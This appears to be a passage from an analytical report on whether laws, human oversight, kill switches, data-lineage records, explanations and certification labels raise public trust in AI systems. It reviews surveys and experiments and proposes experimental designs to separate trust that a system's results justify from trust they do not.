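### Whether people who know the rules trust AI more

In the 47-country study, 83 percent of people were unaware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5 percent in the Czech Republic, where the European Union's AI Act had come into force a few months earlier, to 49 percent in China. A law can still raise trust among people who have never heard of it, but only indirectly, for instance by making the systems they use more reliable.

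Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI correlates strongly with the belief that current rules are adequate (0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In their statistical model, institutional factors predict trust better than expected benefits, perceived risks or knowledge of AI. They conclude that institutional factors are the strongest drivers of trust.

The evidence doesn't establish that, because people who already trust AI may assume that the rules are good enough. The two measures also overlap. One of the four statements about adequate rules is that there are enough safeguards to make the respondent feel comfortable with AI, which is close to asking whether she trusts it. The "institutional" part of the model combines beliefs about the law with confidence in universities, hospitals, technology companies and government. A person who thinks well of her local hospital would score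 higher on this part without knowing anything about regulation.

Comparing people who know of a law with people who don't would be more informative, but the two groups differ in other ways. Those who know of a law are also more likely to have had training in AI, and people with training are almost twice as likely to trust AI. People's claims about what they know are also unreliable. In the Rutgers survey, 82 percent of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49 percent of 12 statements about it correctly, which is no better than guessing.

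Adding more surveys of the same kind won't solve this. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 percent relied on surveys, while 12.4 percent used experiments within surveys. Some sources also appear to agree because they draw on the same data. For example, the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used compilation, draws on the Melbourne and KPMG study.

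### Comparing countries

In Finland, 86 percent of people say AI needs regulation, 23 percent think the present rules are adequate and 25 percent are willing to trust AI. In India, the figures are 48, 73 and 76 percent. Finland is subject to the AI Act, while India had no general AI law at the time of the survey. Trust is lower in the country with the AI law, but a comparison of only two countries cannot show that regulation reduces trust.

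Public attitudes also differ widely among countries with the same law. The EU's AI Act covers Spain, Finland and Latvia, so it can't explain the differences between them. More than half of Spaniards are willing to trust AI, about twice the Finnish share. In Latvia, 52 percent think the rules are adequate.

Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI itself. This fits China and India, where most people have at least moderate confidence in their government's use of AI. It also fits Japan, where at least half have little such confidence and trust in AI is among the lowest. It doesn't fit Spain, where at least half also lack confidence in the government. Income and experience also matter, since people in emerging economies use AI more and report more benefits from it.

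Politics can change trust within a single country. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans in the Rutgers survey said they were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 percent for Democrats and 56 percent for Republicans. Both groups live under the same federal rules, so the likeliest explanation is that a Republican president took office in between, though the survey can't prove it. Confidence across all respondents stayed at 46 percent, so the average doesn't show either change.

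### Trust after the AI Act

Trust in AI did not rise in the months after the EU adopted the AI Act. Between 2022 and 2024, willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries for which Gillespie and colleagues have data from both years. The share of Germans who thought the rules were adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent, although the Act came into force during that period. Worry rose by more than 20 points in Estonia, Finland and the Netherlands.

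This is weak evidence that the Act failed, because trust also declined outside the EU, most steeply in Japan, where the share willing to rely on AI fell from 43 to 21 percent. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so between the two surveys millions of people tried generative AI and read about its mistakes. The Act's main duties hadn't begun to apply, and those for high-risk systems still haven't. A fairer test would compare trends in EU countries and similar non-EU countries, such as Switzerland, before and after those duties begin. It would also have to record which respondents had heard of the duties.

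Trust can also rise without new rules. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The United States had no general federal AI law in any of those years.

### Using AI without trusting it

In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent in less than two years, while confidence in AI did not change. Almost a third of employed people said that their job requires them to use AI, and the usage figures count such people as users whether or not they trust it.

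Convenience has a similar effect. In the 47-country study, 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. People had more faith in its ability to give useful answers than in its safety or its effect on others. Using AI despite limited trust is reasonable for drafting letters, because the user can read the result before sending it, but it is little evidence of whether the same person would accept a fraud score that she never sees.

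### Small investors after trading halts

None of these surveys asked about trading halts, so evidence on investors' confidence comes mainly from what they did with their money. For most of the rest of 2010 after the Flash Crash in May, Americans withdrew more from mutual funds that hold domestic shares than they put in, according to the Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association. Commentators often read this as a loss of confidence, but investors had also made large net withdrawals during the 2008 financial crisis, and the Greek debt crisis was frightening them in the same weeks as the Flash Crash.

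The SEC approved the first trading halts for individual stocks in June 2010. Investors kept withdrawing money from funds through 2011 and 2012, so the halts did not visibly bring small investors back, though they may have kept some from leaving. Fund flows can't isolate the halts' effect because they reflect every reason people buy and sell.

The staggered introduction of the halts allows a better comparison. They applied first to shares in the S&P 500, and in September 2010 the SEC extended them to the rest of the Russell 1000, a broader index. If halts reassured small investors, their trading in S&P 500 shares should have recovered earlier that summer than their trading in the shares not yet covered. This comparison would test only investors who knew which shares were covered, and probably not many did.

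South Korean investors behaved differently in 2026. According to Herald Business, individuals were large net buyers on 26 June, when the whole market halted. That doesn't mean the halt had reassured them. Some may have thought that shares had become cheap, and others may have wanted to win back earlier losses.

Leaving the market can be just as hard to interpret. When a broker sells an indebted investor's shares after a margin call, the investor drops out of the market even if their view of it hasn't changed. To measure confidence, researchers would have to separate forced sales from voluntary ones and ask investors what they knew about the halt rule, because the Korean trading totals don't show either.

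### Driverless cars after suspensions

The best-known American surveys do not show a loss of confidence in driverless cars after California suspended Cruise in October 2023. In the American Automobile Association's annual survey, 68 percent of drivers said in January 2023 that they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure was 66 percent a year later, three months after the suspension, and 61 percent in early 2025. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points between 2023 and 2026. Most of those who changed their minds now think it drives about as well as people do.

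None of these national figures isolates the effect of the suspension. Most Americans had never seen a Cruise taxi, and some may have heard about the dragged pedestrian but not the suspension, or about neither. The crash should have lowered trust, and the regulator's action might have restored some of it. If these effects cancelled out, the surveys would look the same as if nobody had noticed either event.

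Passenger numbers seem to be stronger evidence of trust, though they also partly reflect how many rides a company can offer. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, but over that period it also added cars, extended its service areas and opened its San Francisco service to everyone. Cruise's former customers also had no other driverless taxi to use. Waymo could provide this many rides even if most residents would never use the service.

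California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips in November 2026 will be no easier to interpret. A trip to the airport takes longer on city streets, so even passengers who trust the cars completely may switch to ordinary taxis, and a fall in ridership could reflect inconvenience rather than fear. A better measure would compare short city trips, which never used a freeway, with the same kind of trips in a city where Waymo had never offered freeway rides.

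British attitudes to driverless cars show that opinion may depend little on experience. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 93 percent of respondents had heard of driverless cars, though hardly anyone in Britain could have taken one as a taxi at the time. Driverless cars were the least popular of the eight uses of AI in the survey. The most common worry, chosen by 69 percent, was that the cars would be unreliable, and 66 percent worried about who would be accountable for mistakes. A regulator's power to suspend a fleet addresses both worries, but the survey didn't ask whether respondents knew of such a power.

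### Trust in government after Robodebt and the Dutch scandal

Australians' trust in their federal government rose sharply in 2020, a few months after Robodebt ended. The pandemic had begun by then, and people in many countries rallied behind their governments, so the rise should not be credited to the end of the scheme. Dutch trust in parliament also rose in 2020, to its highest level since Statistics Netherlands began measuring it in 2012, and then fell steeply. The parliamentary report on the childcare benefits scandal came out in December 2020, just before the fall, but the following months also brought a curfew, a long dispute over forming a new government and growing anger about the pandemic rules.

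Later surveys have the same problem. Australian trust in the federal government was higher in late 2023, after the royal commission's report on Robodebt, than in 2021. But voters had replaced the government in between, and the commission criticised ministers who had already lost office. In the Netherlands, the share of people concerned about the risks of AI rose from 67 percent in 2022 to 85 percent in 2024, one of the largest increases Gillespie and colleagues found. The childcare benefits scandal had broken well before the 2022 survey, so it can't be a simple explanation for the rise.

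National averages also obscure changes in trust among the people who were harmed. Robodebt claimed money from roughly 2 percent of Australian adults. If trust in government had fallen by 40 percentage points among them and stayed the same among everyone else, the national figure would have dropped by less than 1 point. A typical poll of 2,000 people, with a margin of error of about 2 points, would not have detected that drop.

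Surveys of people who depend on benefits would be far more sensitive than surveys of the general public, most of whom do not know that such systems exist. Only 18 percent of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare. Once researchers described it, 59 percent were concerned, up from 44 percent two years earlier. Claimants know more about what is at stake, but they can rarely go elsewhere, so researchers would have to ask them whether they trust the system rather than infer it from the number of applications.

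## Experiments on whether safeguards raise trust

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether news of a safeguard changed anyone's trust, because researchers decide at random who hears it.

### Telling people that a human takes part

In 2021 Naomi Aoki published an online experiment about using AI to help draw up nursing care plans in Japan. Some respondents read an assurance that humans were still in the decision loop. According to Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a larger share of these respondents than of the others trusted a plan made with AI more than one made without it. Aoki also told some respondents why the government would use AI, but found no strong evidence that this mattered.

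The respondents were told that a human was involved, but not how well that person did the job. They were also Japanese, whereas the AI Act is meant to win the trust of EU citizens. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt reviewed experiments and surveys on trust in public-sector AI and found none that included EU citizens.

Results from medical experiments are more mixed. Juravle and colleagues asked people to imagine a first and a second diagnosis, each from either a human doctor or an AI. According to the summary in *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, people trusted an AI's diagnosis more when a human confirmed it, but an AI's confirmation hardly changed their trust in a human's diagnosis. Telling participants that the AI was more accurate than the doctor made little difference to their trust in it, so they evidently valued the human for something other than accuracy.

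In 2024 Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI, or to an AI and a doctor together, than when it was attributed to a doctor alone. So involving a human does not always restore the trust lost by using an AI, although the label may have left people unsure how much the doctor had done.

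Public decisions show a similar pattern, though it depends on the task. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) cites British research by Haesevoets and colleagues, in which people strongly preferred to have AI advise and an official decide. In an American experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, participants trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic court, although they accepted it might be quicker and cheaper. But when Kennedy and colleagues asked people to forecast political events and reoffending, participants gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a human expert's. They gave the expert's advice more weight if the expert had seen the algorithm's advice first.

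These results can be reconciled because a forecaster mainly wants to be right, while someone in court also wants a judge to understand her situation. In Yalcin's experiment, people trusted algorithmic judges less when a case had emotional complications, but not when it had technical ones.

Human oversight can also reassure only people who trust the kind of human doing it. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students to choose a guide for each of 30 situations, from finding out when something was invented to wanting revenge. Students with less trust in other people chose AI more often. The researchers did not vary that trust at random, so something else may explain the link, and their sample was small. Still, a claimant whom a caseworker has treated badly may not be much reassured to hear that a caseworker checks the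 program.

### Oversight of a program that is often wrong

*Governing algorithmic decisions*, by Waldman and Martin, comes closest to comparing the value of oversight with the value of accuracy. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group of 294 judged decisions made by a computer program, and another of 305 judged the same decisions made by humans. Each person rated 30 vignettes about repairing potholes, funding schools, sending out police patrols, granting health services or releasing prisoners on parole.

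The vignettes included an error rate between 10 and 50 percent. When a program made the decision, they also stated that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, that it told citizens a program was deciding, or that it did neither. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
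|---|---|
| Program with a human overseer | 8.9 |
| Program, with notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| Program, with neither | −26.4 |
| Humans | −8.7 |

In the study's statistical model, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered a program's legitimacy score by about 11 points. Programs with an overseer scored about 11 points higher than those with a notice and about 34 points higher than those with neither. A program that is wrong 40 percent of the time but has an overseer would therefore score about the same as one that is wrong 10 percent of the time and has neither an overseer nor a notice.

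The vignettes didn't specify whether the error rate included the overseer's corrections, so a participant could reasonably assume that she would correct many of the mistakes. The finding may therefore not show that people value the appearance of control over results, though it seems to.

The 34-point gap is also partly due to the comparison condition. Participants in the "neither" condition were explicitly told that the organisation provided no oversight, which may have struck them as negligent. The 11-point advantage of oversight over a notice is stronger evidence. It was largest for parole (19 points) and police patrols (17), and there was no reliable difference for potholes.

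Programs with oversight scored higher than humans deciding alone. However, the vignettes about humans mentioned no oversight, so the fair comparison would be with a parole board that also had someone checking its work.

The evidence on notices is weaker. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate*, a related study of decisions by companies, Martin and Waldman (2022) found that notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. People may view an organisation that gives notice more favourably only when they compare it with one that openly refuses to.

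### A small power to change the answer

People can also be given some control over a program. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with money at stake, so they measured reliance as well as opinion. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real students had ranked in a mathematics test, on a scale of 100. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 places on average. More accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

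When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose to use the model. That share rose to 76 percent when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 places, and to 73 percent when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people online, reduced the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
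|---|---|---|
| None | 47 percent | – |
| 2 places | 68 percent | 1.3 places |
| 5 places | 71 percent | 2.6 places |
| 10 places | 71 percent | 5.0 places |

The forecasts had an average error of 17.5 places, so people who could move them by two places would remove at most about 11 percent of the error, even if they always adjusted in the right direction. Yet allowing this small adjustment raised use of the model by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as allowing an adjustment of ten places.

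Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more, because the model forecast better than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether the same small concession would also make people use a model that was worse than their own judgement. If it would, it could be used to promote bad models as well as good ones. The housing agency could, for instance, let claimants attach a comment to their file and find that they accepted the fraud score more readily, even if the comment never changed a decision.

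### Decisions that nobody can challenge or reverse

None of these experiments asked people about a circuit breaker or a kill switch. Research on whether people can challenge or undo automated decisions is a rough substitute. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report such an experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. They registered their predictions in advance, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

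Each participant read three scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail. Each scenario described, at random, officials doing the work, an AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency, or the same AI with an added paragraph about a risk. The risk was that people might not be able to contest the AI's decisions fully, that the state would come to depend on AI and lose the human capacity to do the work, or that it was hard to see how the AI reached its decisions.

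Reading only about the AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, which the researchers call a moderate increase. But it also raised people's sense of losing control, from 4.14 with officials alone to about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. That sense reached 5.36 when people could not contest decisions and 5.43 when the state depended on the AI. All three risks also lowered trust in government below its level with officials alone, and about two thirds of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

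Of the three warnings, the one about dependence is the most relevant to kill switches. A government that has dismissed its caseworkers can still switch off the program, but then nobody can pay the housing benefit. People seem to care about this once they hear of it.

Adding a safeguard may not raise trust by as much as its absence lowers it. Many people may assume that they can appeal against a decision, as they usually can, so confirming it would tell them nothing new, while learning that they can't would be a shock. Wuttke and colleagues could test this by adding a sentence to the warning about dependence, saying that the agency keeps enough trained staff to stop the program and do the work by hand. If trust then returned to the level found for the beneficial AI, the ability to stop the program would have repaired the damage done by the warning. Trust would have to rise above that level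 to show that this ability creates trust of its own.

Telling people about a kill switch could also backfire. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a warning from British research for an ethical framework on data science in government that talking to the public about too many hypothetical risks might reduce trust. An experiment on kill switches would therefore need a control group told about neither the danger nor the switch.

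### Showing people where the data came from

In experiments on data lineage, the content of the record has lowered trust as well as raised it. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) gave 27 people descriptions of four systems, used for bail decisions, university admissions, recognising facial expressions and identifying speakers. Each description came with an explanation of how the training data had been collected, whom it covered and what errors it contained. Some explanations showed fairly balanced data, and others contained warning signs, such as a group with very few examples.

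On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 31 for balanced data and 26.5 for data with warning signs. Fairness ratings fell from 22.5 to 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. People with no background in machine learning responded much as experts did. All participants found the explanations about equally informative whether the data was balanced or had warning signs.

In interviews, 22 of the 27 participants told Anik and Bunt that their trust depended on what the explanation contained. The other five trusted the systems more simply because somebody had published an explanation. The study is too small to show whether that proportion holds in the general public, but if it does, a developer could gain some trust by publishing a document that few people read. One participant said they would have trusted a system more without the explanation, because they had imagined that a clever algorithm processed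 the data, when the developers had in fact paid online workers to do it.

Everyone in the study saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether publishing one raises or lowers trust compared with publishing nothing. Participants also spent about half an hour on the explanations and questionnaires, far longer than most claimants would. The explanations would not have exposed the fault in Irena Novak's case. A summary of the housing agency's data might have shown a good mix of ages, incomes and districts, with no sign of the false entry in the building register.

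In 2023, Kevin Feng and colleagues studied provenance for pictures and video with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw social media posts with or without a record of who had made an image and how it had been edited. The record often lowered trust in deceptive images, as lineage records should, especially when it showed that somebody had combined several pictures into one. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest images.

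That side effect matters for AI developers because many training datasets have incomplete records. A developer with sound data but incomplete records could lose trust by publishing them, while a competitor that publishes nothing would avoid that scrutiny. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2023) accept that such explanations can do harm and propose studying how to limit it. One remedy would be to require all developers to publish their records and mark gaps in a standard way that is clearly different from a sign of tampering.

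### Explanations and labels in place of audits

Claimants are more likely to see an explanation of their own result, or a label saying that an auditor has approved the system, than a lineage record. Researchers have tested both explanations and labels, though neither is the same as reading an auditor's report.

René Kizilcec's 2016 experiment is unusual because the participants had a real interest in the result. In it, 103 students on an online course graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received an explanation of how the adjustment worked. When Kizilcec also gave them the detailed figures behind their own grade, the explanation no longer helped. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the process equally, whatever information they received.

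A general survey would miss this pattern, because most people have not just received an unfavourable algorithmic decision. For the housing agency, the pattern suggests including a short explanation in letters refusing claims. Publishing the model's complete workings would probably build less trust, though auditors might need them.

In 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared two kinds of openness, using imagined cases of a refused visa and suspected welfare fraud. Explaining the reasons for a decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection. The effects differed between the two cases, so an agency can't assume that an explanation that reassures visa applicants will also reassure people it suspects of fraud. Kennedy and colleagues found that transparency had no strong effect.

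Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues tested certification labels in a 2023 survey of 302 people. A label raised trust and willingness to use an AI, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, people thought a label could ease worries about privacy but would help less with worries about how well the AI performed. The study did not compare identical labels from thorough and careless auditors, which participants could not have told apart.

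### Imagined cases and real choices

Most of these participants had nothing at stake. Waldman and Martin's respondents spent about ten minutes on 30 vignettes, or 20 seconds each. Someone who reads 30 similar paragraphs soon notices which sentences change, and may give them more weight than she would in ordinary life. A claimant reads one letter, which might mention the caseworker in a single line below the news that her rent money has stopped. Mentioning oversight in a real letter is therefore likely to have a smaller effect than the one measured.

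Wuttke and colleagues kept each scenario on the screen for at least 30 seconds and then asked participants about their trust in the national government generally. After such brief exposure, participants probably answered with the scenario still in mind, and the effect on their trust would probably fade unless the news kept repeating the same message.

Choices with consequences are better evidence of reliance. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26 percent of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40 percent for one by a human. People were also more willing to choose AI if a doctor made the final decision on treatment.

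Other researchers now record both people's opinions and their behaviour. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 59 nurses and 9 physicians evaluate 21 cases each. They recorded the clinicians' trust in the AI's recommendation for each case and whether they accepted it.

Even fewer of these experiments examine repeated use. Dietvorst and colleagues partly did so in a third study, in which 818 people completed ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to use an algorithm again. They still felt in control after one disappointing set of results, but two rounds in one sitting are weak evidence of how people would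 respond over years of dealing with a benefits office.

The experiments on human oversight have a more basic limitation. Aoki's participants only read about a human in the loop on a screen, and Waldman and Martin's only read about a professional. Neither overseer caught or missed any errors, so these experiments can't show whether trust would have depended on the quality of the oversight.

### Trust in a reviewer who changes nothing

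In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks readers to compare two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatment. The AI works alone at one, while doctors review its plans at the other. Most people would probably prefer the second. According to the article, patients may expect a doctor to catch mistakes, notice what is unusual about their case, explain the plan, listen to objections and take responsibility if something goes wrong.

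Patients may find the doctor's presence reassuring even if she cannot explain the AI's reasoning, spot its mistakes or change the plan. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt call trust "gameable" because a developer could raise it by installing oversight that has little or no effect on decisions.

This can happen even when the developer is honest. If people trust a program equally whether its reviewer has ten minutes per case or 90 seconds, an agency with a tight budget gains no trust by paying for the ten minutes. Laux warns that people can come to harm by trusting ineffective oversight.

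A human reviewer can leave tenants worse off by making them less likely to appeal. Suppose that ten of the housing agency's suspensions are wrong on a given day, and that every appeal by an innocent tenant succeeds. With no reviewer, six of the ten tenants appeal and get their money back. The agency then announces that a caseworker checks every suspension. She corrects one of the ten, but only 30 percent of the other nine appeal, because they assume that someone has already looked at their case. An average of 2.7 tenants win their appeals, so the total who get their money back, including the one she corrected, falls from 6 to 3.7.

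In general, let a be the share of wrongly suspended tenants who appeal when there is no reviewer, b the share who appeal when they know of one, and c the share of errors that she corrects. She helps only if

c > (a − b)/(1 − b)

Here, she would have to correct more than 43 percent of the errors. The 30 percent figure for the drop in appeals is an assumption, not an estimate. But an agency can measure the actual drop, and a safeguard that reassures people without reducing their appeals would be much less dangerous.

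Laux replies that institutions should plan for fallible reviewers. An agency that publishes tests of its reviewers and lets outsiders check their work gives the public a reason to trust it that a bad agency would find hard to imitate. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt add that a right to hold someone accountable is not enough if nobody uses it. They also want impartial intermediaries, since most citizens can't assess the evidence.

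Some of the experiments show that people respond to information about a system's quality when they get it in a form they can use. Anik and Bunt's participants trusted systems less when the data looked bad. Waldman and Martin's participants rated a program's legitimacy at 17.7 on average when it was wrong 10 percent of the time, and at −25.6 when it was wrong half the time.

People may respond too strongly to an algorithm's mistakes, though. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better. A visible correction is evidence both that the safeguard works and that the program was wrong. An agency that announced every corrected suspension might therefore be trusted less than one that corrected fewer and didn't announce them.

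If someone outside the agency planted errors for a caseworker to find, publishing the share she caught would be more informative than announcing her corrections.

### Varying both the reviewer and what people hear

An experiment could separate deserved from undeserved trust if it used real reviewers of known quality. Suppose researchers hire people online to copy out 20 handwritten receipts each. For each receipt, a worker can sell her copy for a fixed 85 cents or let a program judge it, in which case she gets 1 euro if the program accepts the copy and nothing if it rejects it. Everyone knows that the program wrongly rejects one correct copy in five.

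In some groups, a person reviews the rejections. A careful reviewer reverses 75 percent of the wrong ones, which leaves 5 percent of correct copies unpaid. A careless reviewer reverses only 5 percent of them, which leaves 19 percent unpaid. The researchers assign workers at random to six groups:

| Reviewer | What workers hear | Average pay from the program for a correct copy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
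| None | A program judges the copies | 80 cents | Fixed price |
| Careless | A person reviews rejections | 81 cents | Fixed price |
| Careful | A person reviews rejections | 95 cents | Program |
| Careless | The same, and she caught 5 of 100 planted errors | 81 cents | Fixed price |
| Careful | The same, and she caught 75 of 100 planted errors | 95 cents | Program |
| Careful | A program judges the copies | 95 cents | Program |

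Workers make their first choice before seeing any results, so it shows the effect of the announcement alone. The second and third groups heard the same announcement, so they should choose the program about equally often. If they choose it more often than workers without a reviewer, the mention of a human has raised reliance on the program. When the reviewer is careless, that reliance is a mistake and costs a worker 4 cents a copy on average.

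The fourth and fifth groups test Laux's reply. If publishing the test makes trust depend on performance, workers will choose the program when the reviewer caught 75 errors and avoid it when she caught 5. If they still choose it more often with the careless reviewer than with none, having a human reviewer reassures people even when they know she catches few errors. That would be a serious problem for any policy that relies on disclosure. With about 390 workers in each group, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent on the first choice.

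The later choices show what people learn from experience. The sixth group has a careful reviewer but is never told about her, so any extra trust there must come from better results. The researchers could also tell half of the workers in the other careful-reviewer groups about each reversal, and pay the rest without telling them. Of 20 correct copies, the program would wrongly reject about four, and the careful reviewer would reverse three of those rejections. Workers who get the notices would learn of all four errors, while the others would learn only of the one that remains, though both would earn the same. If workers who get the notices abandon the program more often, then showing people corrections reduces trust that the system's results justify.

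Researchers could test a circuit breaker in the same way by giving the program a fault halfway through that makes it reject almost everything. In one group, an automatic stop pauses the program once it rejects eight out of ten copies. In another, the threshold is so high that the stop never trips. Both groups are told beforehand only that the program has an automatic stop, and a third group is told nothing. Comparing the groups' choices before the fault would show whether hearing about the stop reassures or worries people, and comparing their choices afterwards would show whether seeing it work matters more.

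Workers would need to learn the truth at the end and receive any pay that a careless reviewer or a useless threshold had cost them. Losing a few cents is also very different from losing rent money, so an agency that already planned to publish tests of its caseworkers could start in some local offices, chosen by lottery, before others. Every claimant would keep the right to appeal. An outside auditor would re-examine a random sample of suspensions in all the offices, identify the wrong ones, and count how many of those tenants had appealed. If published tests work as Laux hopes, appeals by wrongly suspended tenants should fall only in offices whose caseworkers catch most of the errors.
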